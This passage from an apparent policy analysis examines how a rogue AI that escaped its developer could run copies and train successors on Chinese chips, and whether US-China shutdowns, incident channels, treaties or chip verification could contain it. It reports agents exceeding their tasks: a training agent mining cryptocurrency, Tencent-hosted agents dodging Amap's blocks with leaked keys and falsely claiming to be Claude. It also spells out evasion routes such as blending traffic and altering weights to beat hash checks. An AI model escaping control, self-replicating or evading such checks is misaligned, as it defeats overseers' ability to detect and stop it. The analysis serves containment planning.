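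How the team noticed the mining matters more for containment than why the agent did it. The alarm came from a security product rather than from the people supervising the training. Illicit cryptocurrency mining is common on cloud servers, so firewalls are set up to detect it. An agent that used the same chips to run a second copy of itself would produce much less distinctive traffic, especially on machines that already run AI models all day.

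Outsiders noticed the next Chinese case. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, a large group of AI agents on Tencent's cloud tried to get information from Amap, Alibaba's map service, mostly about matters such as which zoo entrance visitors use. When Amap blocked them, they tried to get round its protections and used access keys that other people had left in public code. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues traced the agents and exchanged messages with some of them (*We found a Chinese fleet*, 2026). The activity continued for four days after they published a first report on 4 October.

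Tencent said the agents came from tests of other companies' models and had browsed in ways it didn't intend. According to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, this seems to be the first time a major Chinese company has acknowledged rogue behaviour by its agents. The case was mild. Most of the 2,818 recorded attempts failed, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that the agents stayed in their sandbox and that the researchers found no access to private systems. The agents exceeded their task, but Tencent could still stop them, so they were rogue only in a loose sense.

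TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that the servers the researchers traced were in Hong Kong. Hong Kong's internet lies outside the mainland's filter, so the case is little evidence of whether the filter would have stopped the agents. The agents' own statements were not reliable evidence of which models they were, since some said they were Anthropic's Claude, which the researchers think is unlikely. A rogue AI might give an equally unreliable answer if an investigator asked where it came from.

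An AI that started inside Alibaba or Tencent would be close to a lot of other hardware, because both companies develop models and rent out chips. If it escaped its sandbox into the wider company network, it might reach the company's other machines without passing any customer check. The company's engineers could shut those machines down if they realised what was happening. After the Amap incident, Tencent said it was strengthening its network controls and its monitoring of agents, and ByteDance announced a new unit for model and agent safety that same week.

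## Could a rogue AI do useful work on Chinese chips?

A rogue AI could probably do useful work on most of the AI chips in China. About half of the country's AI computing power at the end of 2025 came from foreign chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, which run CUDA programs unchanged. The AI would have to adapt its software before using Huawei's Ascend chips. It could then run copies of itself on them fairly efficiently, but training a successor would take far longer than on the same number of Nvidia's newest chips.

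### The foreign half of the stock

By ChinaTalk's count, legal imports and smuggled chips together made up this share of the stock at the end of 2025:

(460,000 + 452,000) ÷ 1,816,000 ≈ 50%

With Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, the foreign share would be 55%.

Huawei's production is bringing the share down. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100e of new Ascend chips in 2026, which would give:

912,000 ÷ (1,816,000 + 880,000) ≈ 34%

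This leaves out everything China imports or smuggles in 2026. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong entered the mainland, the foreign share would go back up to 46%.

These percentages also understate how much foreign chips matter for inference, because H100e undervalues the H20. A rough alternative is to count each H20 as one H100 and each Ascend by its memory speed. Based on the specifications in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), a 910B then counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about one. By this measure, foreign chips made up about two-thirds of China's inference capacity at the end of 2025.

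Some escaped AIs would need new software even to run on Nvidia's chips, for instance if their developers ran them on chips designed by Google or Amazon. This would be a small obstacle, because free programs for running models on Nvidia hardware are easy to find.

### Moving a model to Ascend

A model's code is a sequence of operators, standard steps such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each operator needs a kernel, a small program that carries out the step on a particular type of chip. Most developers write models in PyTorch, a framework that finds the right kernel automatically. Huawei has been connecting its Ascend chips to PyTorch and to vLLM, a popular program for running models, so a model that uses only common operators may need few changes to run on Ascend.

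Unusual operators cause more trouble. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's 910C chips. A single training step involved 101 types of operator and more than 200,000 kernel launches. The slowest operator was part of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which lets the model process only selected parts of a long text. This operator took 17% of the computing time. While it ran, the chip's arithmetic units were mostly idle, and most of the time went on moving data and working out which data to fetch.

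Writing a fast kernel takes detailed knowledge of the chip. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan et al., 2026) explains that an Ascend programmer has to decide how to cut the data into tiles, where in the chip's memory to put them, and when the separate matrix and vector units should work on them. On one version of the 910B, for example, data moves at full speed only if each row is a multiple of 512 bytes long.

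Chips can also differ in the number formats they support. DeepSeek trains its models in 8-bit floating point, which the 910C can't use. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has converted its models to 8-bit whole numbers to run them on that chip. Conversion adds rounding errors, so someone has to check that the model still works properly. The Ascend 950 doesn't require this conversion.

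A large model also has to run on many chips at once, and the chips spend much of their time exchanging data. Huawei's main system for this, the CloudMatrix 384, links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks with copper and optical cables. Each chip can send about 400 gigabytes a second to the others, even when all are sending at the same time. Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system links only 72 chips, but at 900 gigabytes a second each. The software has to divide the model among the chips to suit these links. When the T-Rex team first measured its training run, communication took up 52% of the chips' working time.

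Huawei is moving to much larger systems, with up to 8,192 chips. Chips that are far apart in these systems have to share links, so performance will depend more on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI points out that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well such a system would work.

The AI would then have to debug its code. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman wrote that developers often called Huawei's CANN software unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei was sending teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other big customers to help them move their CUDA code. A rogue AI couldn't get that help unless it posed as a customer.

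The Ascend 950 should make it easier to move CUDA programs to Ascend chips. Earlier Ascend chips apply each instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, while CUDA programs divide the work among many small threads. The 950 has hardware for both methods. A CUDA kernel would still need translating, but a programmer could probably keep more of its structure.

An AI could avoid much of this work if its design resembled a model Huawei already supports. Huawei says its entire line of linked Ascend systems is "fully adapted" to running DeepSeek V4, according to the South China Morning Post. A rogue AI built on V4's freely downloadable weights could use Huawei's existing software unchanged. A secret model from an American company might use operators that nobody has written for Ascend.

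### What coding agents make cheaper

AI coding agents now help most with writing and speeding up kernels, but they first need information about the chip. *AgenticCANN* (2026) reports that without it, standard language models couldn't write Ascend kernels that compiled, except for trivial operators. A likely reason, according to *AscendCraft* (2026), is that programmers have published far less code for chips like Ascend than for Nvidia's, so language models have had few examples to learn from.

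Agents do much better with documentation, a record of earlier attempts and a real chip to test on. Gao and colleagues at Huawei summarise several such projects. EvoKernel, a system that keeps a record of what worked before, raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83%. With AscendKernelGen, a model trained for the task, the share of medium-difficulty kernels that compiled within ten attempts rose from 0% to 95.5%, but a kernel that compiles can still give wrong answers.

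The T-Rex team built an agent called AuraKernel to speed up kernels that already worked. It changes the code, compiles it, checks the output against a test it can't edit, and times it on a real Ascend chip. It keeps a change only if the kernel becomes at least 2% faster. AuraKernel sped up the slow sparse-attention operator by up to 1.24 times and 14 simpler operators by an average of 2.06 times. All these results come from the tools' developers, but they are consistent with each other.

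An agent writing kernels needs a reliable way to test them as well as a chip. Gao and colleagues list ways agents have scored well without writing a good kernel, such as calling an existing library or returning stored answers. A rogue AI would gain nothing by cheating on its own tests, but if those tests were poor, it could mistake a bad kernel for a good one.

A foreign AI would therefore have to get a few Ascend chips before it could finish adapting its software. It would need to do this work only once for each type of chip, since every later copy could use the same kernels. The difference between CUDA and CANN would therefore delay only the first copy.

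Agents probably help less with faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together. Testing a fix may occupy a whole cluster, and the cause may be a bad cable or a failing chip rather than the code.

### The record on inference

Chinese companies already run large models on Ascend, but most claims about speed come from Huawei or its partners. *DeepSeek V4*, a newsletter article, reports that in DeepSeek's tests, a new way of dividing its model among chips made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. A similar speed-up doesn't mean that the chips are equally fast, although the article treats it as evidence of equal performance.

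Independent measurements are scarce. ChinaTalk notes that Huawei's hardware hasn't been through ClusterMAX, an outside rating of AI cloud services. In a DeepSeek test cited by Blablová and Rahman, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. DeepSeek needs accurate results to decide which chips to buy, but it also works closely with Huawei.

Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300, a much newer design than the H100, can do as much inference as about three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that his company's 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's, which is a similar ratio. Cunningham took the GB300's performance from a published benchmark but estimated the Ascends' performance with his own model.

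Ascend's disadvantage is smaller in inference because memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits how fast the chips run. A GB300 has about five times the arithmetic speed of a 950DT but only twice the memory speed. Cunningham also estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the older 910C uses roughly three times as much.

New models can run into software problems on any hardware. SemiAnalysis reported that when V4 came out, Nvidia's own inference software didn't run it well, and AMD's had problems for the first few days. A rogue AI with an unusual design might therefore need to fix some software to run well on American chips too.

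### The record on training

Training on Ascend is harder, and no outside group has verified a large run. In the table, utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed used for the model's own calculations.

| Model | Chips | Part of training | Reported result | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | About 6,000 Ascends | A tuned training run | 30% utilisation | Huawei |
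| DeepSeek R2 | Ascends, number unknown | Full training, attempted | No successful run | Press reports, August 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Ascends, perhaps with Nvidia chips | Unspecified part | Model released in April 2026 | Huawei |
| LongCat-2.0 | More than 50,000 Chinese chips | Full training | Finished without going back to an earlier save | Meituan |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 910Cs in CloudMatrix 384 systems | Post-training | 34% utilisation | Shenzhen Loop Area Institute |

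DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascend chips did the most damage to their reputation. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek couldn't complete a single successful training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN, and went back to Nvidia for training. That was more than a year ago, and the results from 2026 are considerably better.

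Accounts of how DeepSeek trained V4 disagree. Fortune (2026) writes that DeepSeek said it used Ascend chips to train the model. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relays a Reuters report, says more narrowly that Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and that DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia's. The narrower claim is safer because it names the company that made it and the model it applies to.

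It also matters which part of the training Huawei meant. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, which takes a huge amount of arithmetic on chips that constantly exchange results. In post-training, the developer improves the pre-trained model's behaviour and skills. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into writing the answers, which is inference. Cunningham concludes that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle much of its post-training, but that there is no evidence DeepSeek used them to pre-train V4.

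LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, is the best evidence that Chinese chips can pre-train a large model. Meituan didn't name the chips, but it said they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which suggests the Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. Meituan hasn't published how long the run actually took, how fully it used the chips or how often machines failed. LongCat performs worse than the leading models.

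The T-Rex results show how much utilisation depends on software. With the publicly available training recipe, the team reached only 11.67% utilisation on V4-Pro. It raised this to 34.22% by changing how the model was split among the chips, overlapping communication with calculation and rewriting slow kernels. But Tom's Hardware cautions that post-training a model on Ascend doesn't prove that the chips can pre-train a frontier model from scratch.

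Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as a 910C or 950DT, although its specified arithmetic speed is only about five times as high. If that is right, Ascend chips do 40% to 50% less training work, relative to Nvidia's best chips, than their specifications suggest.

### How many copies could run?

DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia, with 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, gives a sense of scale. Take a model with 1 trillion weights of 8 bits, or one byte, each. The weights need 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and a 950DT has up to 144:

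1,000 ÷ 144 ≈ 6.9

Seven chips could just hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Eight chips leave about 150 gigabytes for this, and 16 leave 1,300, which is enough for long documents or many tasks at once. At 8 to 16 chips per copy, the site could hold:

160,000 ÷ 16 = 10,000 copies, up to 160,000 ÷ 8 = 20,000 copies

Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 will have only 96 gigabytes of memory each. Each copy would then need 12 to 24 chips to have the same total memory, and the site would hold about 6,700 to 13,300 copies.

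Each copy would also be fast enough to be useful. Eight 950DTs can together read 32 terabytes a second from memory. If the model had to read all its weights for each token, it could produce at most 32 tokens a second in a single conversation. But most large models now use a mixture of experts, so they use only a small part of their weights for each token. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights. A model that read 50 gigabytes per token could in theory produce 640 tokens a second on the same eight chips, though delays between the chips would reduce this a lot.

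A copy can also work on many tasks at the same time, since the chips can read a weight once and use it for several conversations. There could therefore be many more separate agents than copies.

The Ascend site is rated at about 80,000 H100e, but it could hold up to three times as many copies of the same model as 80,000 real H100s because it has more memory per unit of computing power. Each copy needs 13 H100s to hold its weights, so 80,000 H100s would hold only about 6,200 copies.

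### How large a successor could it train?

For training, a better example is Huawei's existing site at Horinger, with about 81,000 H100e. Since most of its chips are 910Cs, the calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed of 0.989 × 10^15 operations a second. At 30% utilisation, a run of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, gives:

81,000 × 0.989 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 operations

This assumes the whole site runs without interruption. Cunningham expects large Ascend runs to make progress only 40% to 75% of the time, because of failures, restarts and communication delays. That would reduce the total to between 0.75 and 1.4 × 10^26. Even that range may be too high, because Huawei reported the 30% figure for a run on about 6,000 chips, and Horinger has more than 110,000.

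It would still be enough for a strong model by Chinese standards. The usual estimate for training multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. For LongCat, that is:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

Cunningham's estimate for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators consider a frontier model, is 2.4 × 10^25. This estimate is less certain because he had to guess how much text Moonshot used. In 90 days, allowing for lost time, Horinger could do three to six times the computation of Kimi K3's final run.

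However, Cunningham thinks the final training run may use a fifth or less of all the computing, including experiments and post-training. If so, developing a model like Kimi K3 would take at least 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, or most of what Horinger could do in those 90 days. An AI that already knew which design worked could skip many of the experiments.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for Kimi K3's final run, with a range of 33 to 146 days, while 50,000 GB300s, Nvidia's best chips, could in theory finish it in about five.

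### Which steps of self-improvement would be slower?

Chinese hardware would slow down some parts of an AI's attempt to improve itself much more than others.

| Step | What it mostly needs | Likely effect of using Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Running more copies | Memory | Small delay at the start, then more chips per copy than with a GB300 |
| Testing ideas on small models | Flexible software | Moderate delay, longer for unusual designs |
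| Post-training | Inference, with some heavy training | Moderate delay |
| Pre-training a successor | Arithmetic and fast, reliable links | Long delay |

Software would be the main problem for experiments. A new kind of attention needs new kernels, and the first version may run slowly. If the gap between the T-Rex team's starting point and its final result is typical, an untuned experiment would take about three times as long as a tuned one. The AI could avoid some of this slowdown by favoring ideas that work with existing kernels, or by running its experiments on Nvidia chips. It could also use chips from smaller Chinese makers, because separate experiments don't have to run on the same hardware.

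A rogue AI would have fewer ways around the problem in pre-training. Chips from different makers use different software, links and number formats, and Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several brands. An AI with 20,000 Nvidia chips in one place and 50,000 Ascends in another could use all of them to run copies of itself, but probably not to train one successor. For that, it would need tens of thousands of chips of the same type, well connected and under its control for weeks, and a single faulty machine could hold up the rest.

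A rogue AI might not need to pre-train anything for some time. It could post-train its existing weights on Ascend chips, as the T-Rex team has already done with a different model of 1.6 trillion parameters, or have thousands of its copies look for better algorithms. If Barnett is right that an AI could make rapid progress through inference alone, Ascend's weakness in training would not slow it much at first.

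## Could China and the United States cut off a rogue AI together?

Together, the United States and China could shut down about 82% of the world's AI computing power. But as of late November 2026, no published agreement requires either country to turn off any servers at the other's request. They have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but haven't published any rules for using it.

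### What a partial shut-off leaves

With 72% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere, a partial shut-off would leave the following amounts running:

| Who shuts down | Share still running | Computing power still running |
|---|---|---|
| Only China | 90% | 18 million H100e |
| Only the United States | 28% | 5.6 million H100e |
| The United States and China | 18% | 3.6 million H100e |
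| Everyone except China | 10% | 2 million H100e |

Even a joint American and Chinese shut-off would leave more computing power running than China has. If every country except China shut off its computing power, the 2 million H100e still running would equal about 25 sites the size of Horinger. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has about 1.2 million H100e, more than half China's total.

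These percentages are little help in judging whether an AI could survive, because it would need only a tiny part of the computing power that remained. The table below assumes a model with a terabyte of weights and three-month training runs at 40% of the chips' maximum speed.

| What the AI wants to do | H100s needed | Share of world total | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 13 | 0.00007% | 0.0007% |
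| Run 1,000 copies | 13,000 | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Repeat Kimi K3's final training run | 7,800 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Train a successor with 10^26 operations | 32,000 | 0.16% | 1.6% |

If governments shut down 99% of the world's AI computing power, 200,000 H100e would remain. That could run about 15,000 copies of the AI, or train six successors of the largest size in the table at once. The amount left matters much less than whether the AI can reach the machines that are still on and keep control of thousands of them without anyone noticing.

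A shut-off also leaves the AI's weights on the server's disks, so the AI could start again when the owner turns the power back on. Someone has to find and erase the copies first. A nationwide shutdown would give engineers more time to do this, but they would have millions of chips to check.

### How Beijing might answer a warning

Suppose an AI escapes from an American company and investigators trace it to servers in China. Washington asks Beijing to shut them down. Beijing would have a good reason to do so if:

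probability that the warning is true × harm a shutdown would prevent > cost of the shutdown

Stopping a few servers costs so little that Beijing should do it even if it thinks the warning is probably false. Larger shutdowns would cost much more than the value of the idle equipment, because companies and public services depend on these machines. China would also fall behind if its rivals kept theirs running. The idle equipment alone would cost surprisingly little. Horinger cost $6.4 billion, so over an assumed life of four years, each idle day wastes about $4.4 million, or about $110 million for 25 such sites.

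An AI that broke into Chinese servers would threaten China as well as the United States. Beijing would be most likely to act on an American warning if it named a small number of machines and Chinese engineers could check it themselves. American investigators could send the servers' internet addresses and hashes of the AI's files, which are short codes that let engineers recognise identical copies. This would reveal little about the model, but the AI could defeat the hash check by slightly changing its weights.

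Beijing could easily suspect that an American warning about a rogue AI was a trick to make China turn off valuable computers, or to see how its engineers respond. The American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). While the United States is openly trying to reduce China's access to computing power, it would have trouble convincing Beijing that a request to switch some off was purely about safety. Stronger evidence might help, but sharing it could expose American intelligence sources or a company's secrets.

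Beijing might conceal the infection if the servers belonged to the military, contained smuggled chips or were poorly secured. It could deny that the AI was there and remove it quietly. That would still contain the AI if it worked, but Washington couldn't tell whether it had. The local operator might also hide the infection from Beijing, even where Chinese rules require a report.

**China could try to use the AI.** It could be much more capable than anything Chinese companies have. Trump claims that American AI is at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, so Beijing might therefore see a stolen American model as valuable. The AI might offer to work for China in exchange for chips. But Beijing would be trusting a system that its developer had failed to control, and risking a serious confrontation if Washington found out.

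Chinese officials could combine these responses by stopping every running copy, truthfully telling Washington that they had done so, and keeping the weights for study. Outsiders could not easily confirm whether they had deleted every file.

### If Beijing sends the warning

Washington would have similar doubts about a warning from Beijing. When Trump refused to slow American AI development in September, he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". An urgent Chinese request to close a large American data centre would look like an attempt to do that. His administration would probably find a warning about a Chinese AI easier to believe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says attackers use them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

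The United States has less to gain from keeping an escaped Chinese model, as long as American models are better and Chinese developers publish many of their weights anyway. Concealment might also be harder in the United States, because journalists, courts and customers can put pressure on companies. OpenAI published a report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but a company worried about its share price or a lawsuit might still delay disclosure.

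A broad shut-off would cost the United States far more than China, because it has about seven times as much AI computing power. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Trump is open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Closing most US AI data centres for weeks might do that, but stopping a few dozen servers wouldn't.

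### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. In September 2026, the two governments held their first AI talks under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit, and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

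| Arrangement | What the governments agreed to do | Published duty to stop a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Exchange views on risks and benefits | None |
| AI incident channel, September | Set up a way to contact each other | None |
| Military crisis communications, September | Sign a memorandum | None |
| Broader action plan, November | Develop a plan for stable relations | None |
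| Military use of AI, November | Keep people involved in decisions | None |

The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says only that the countries agreed to establish a channel for incidents, without defining an incident or giving a start date. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the agreement in much the same way, but uses the term AI where the White House uses "super intelligence".

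Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had also named uncontrollable AI agents as a possible subject for later talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Either step would be useful for containment but would not commit the countries to act.

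The results from Shenzhen were limited. The Chinese statement promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the countries had agreed in principle to explore the incident mechanism, and that its scope and operation were still unclear. This agreement is weaker than the September announcements.

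Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The agreement also wouldn't help much against an escaped AI, which could be running on an ordinary commercial server.

### Would anyone answer in time?

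A contact channel can help within hours if it has trained staff and both sides know what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

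The choice of threshold matters. Triolo thinks an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger. That would cover most escapes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that test, an AI could copy itself to hundreds of idle Chinese servers before anyone had to make a call.

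The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1988 are a better model than a telephone line between presidents. Their staff could exchange messages in agreed formats at any hour. An AI equivalent could send the affected addresses, the file hashes, the time the AI was last seen and the action requested. Each side would also need someone with the authority to order a data centre to disconnect, because a channel that only passes messages between diplomats could easily delay the response by a day.

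Chinese officials might not answer at all if relations were bad. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China could also suspend the AI dialogue, because it has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) rightly argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

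### China's proposals for global rules

China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in 2025. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, possibly based in Shanghai. These proposals support international standards, safety and wider access to AI, but they don't commit China to admitting foreign inspectors or closing a data centre in response to a foreign warning.

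In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), although he later told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Xi's position is more favourable to international rules, but a general call for human control doesn't give Alibaba's engineers a procedure to follow if the US government contacts them.

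### RAND's last resorts

If one government refused to cooperate, others might consider options that don't need its permission. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three such options, all of which would be dangerous or unreliable.

The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon explodes above the atmosphere, and its radiation knocks electrons loose in the air below. Their movement creates a pulse that can send damaging currents through power lines and electronics. It could hit an area within minutes and would affect Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. But one explosion wouldn't cover every data centre in the world, some equipment might survive, and the damage to power grids could kill many people. China would also have good reason to treat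 a nuclear explosion above its territory as an attack.

Another possibility is to shut down the internet. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach, so operators can isolate a network by withdrawing its routes. They can also interfere with the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. A country with few operators can do this fast, as Egypt did in January 2011 when it cut off most of its internet in under an hour. A worldwide shutdown would need a huge number of independent operators to cooperate, and investigators would lose many of their own communications.

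Beijing could probably disconnect China from foreign networks quickly, since state companies run its main international links. This might stop an AI from sending new copies out of the country, whatever chips it was using. But copies inside China could keep running and communicating within each data centre.

Vermeer also considers specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. They could act within hours if someone had built and tested them beforehand. But they would need access to the infected machines, and China would probably treat an American program spreading through its servers as a cyberattack. The programs would also have to work with Huawei's software, and they might get out of control themselves.

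### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a different way to restrain rivals. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seems to be approaching superintelligence or risking losing control of it. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

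A state could begin with spying and hidden interference in a rival's training run. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally to physical attacks. Under the proposal, governments would make these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Each side would then avoid a reckless project because it expected the other to sabotage it.

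Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work so smoothly. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND question how effective sabotage would be and warn of escalation. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) points to unclear red lines and poor visibility into a rival's progress. Both objections are serious. A dangerous training run is harder to detect than a missile launch because, from outside the building, it looks much like any other run.

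MAIM would be even less useful after an AI had escaped, because it aims to deter governments and companies, not the AI itself. A prepared attack on one known data centre could take place within hours, but it wouldn't remove copies elsewhere. Chinese-made chips would offer little protection against an attack on the power supply, though malware that worked on Nvidia's software would probably need rewriting for Huawei's.

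The threat could also make Beijing less likely to believe a real warning. If China expects American sabotage, a request to shut down an important cluster could look like an easier way to get the same result. Washington would need a way to show that it wasn't using the warning to win the AI race.

### Treaties that keep track of chips

A treaty could settle in advance who must act in an emergency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Barnett and colleagues, gives a detailed draft. Its members, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export list. They would also register AI chips and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities.

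Negotiating such a treaty would take far longer than a few days. Once it was working, though, inspectors would already know where the large clusters were and whom to contact. They might be able to stop an AI in one of those clusters within hours if the treaty gave someone clear authority to cut the power.

Small clusters would remain a problem. A cluster just below the limit could run one copy of a very large model, so an AI that controlled 1,000 of these clusters could run 1,000 copies outside monitored facilities. Training a large successor across them would be much harder.

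Another draft, from Scholefield, Martin and Barten's *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would allow more AI development. It would require strict audits above a training threshold and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks became unacceptable. This might prevent a dangerous model from being built, but the power to pause a developer isn't enough to remove copies of a rogue AI from somebody else's servers.

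Chinese-made chips wouldn't automatically defeat either treaty, because the same rules could apply to every manufacturer. But Nvidia's sales records wouldn't help inspectors count Huawei's Ascend chips. Inspectors would need records from Huawei and its chipmaker SMIC, and probably access to their factories. Chips that already exist would be even harder to count. ChinaTalk estimates that China has between 1.1 and 3.0 million H100e, so China could leave 100,000 H100e, more than Horinger has now, out of its declaration without contradicting outside estimates.

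Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. New training methods could also make its limits too loose. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so such a treaty seems far off even if Beijing were willing.

### Could inspectors verify it?

Verification doesn't necessarily require each side to reveal its models. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a method for checking large training runs:

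1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps enough information about its training runs to explain those weights.
3. Inspectors check a random sample of chips and compare their records with the owner's explanation.
4. Governments track the supply of chips, so that no one can collect a large number outside the system.

This could reveal an escaped AI as well, since its weights wouldn't match anything the owner had declared. The chance of finding at least one infected chip is approximately:

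1 − (1 − share of chips the AI uses)^(number of chips checked)

China has roughly 5 million AI chips. If a rogue AI used 1,000 of them and inspectors checked 10,000 at random, they would have an 86% chance of finding it. If it used only 16, their chance would be about 3%. The search could take weeks if people had to visit each site, so this method is better suited to checking compliance than to responding to an escape.

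In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider faster methods and describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A device could record traffic between chips, and inspectors could repeat part of a declared calculation on trusted machines to check that the results match. Another device could monitor electricity use for suspicious patterns.

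China's use of its own chips mainly weakens the layer of security inside the chip. American inspectors would have little reason to trust a security feature that Huawei designed and could secretly change, just as Chinese officials distrust features in Nvidia's chips. Separate devices avoid some of this problem because either country can examine them. They would still have to work with Huawei's fast connections, and inspectors might need their own Ascend chips to repeat a calculation accurately.

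If these devices were already installed, they could raise an alarm within hours, but Baker and colleagues say much of the technology still needs to be built or seriously tested. Their study covers operations with thousands of advanced chips, so a few copies of an escaped AI could be too small for the system to detect. The researchers also warn that governments could abuse such monitoring, which is another reason for China and the United States to limit what it reveals.

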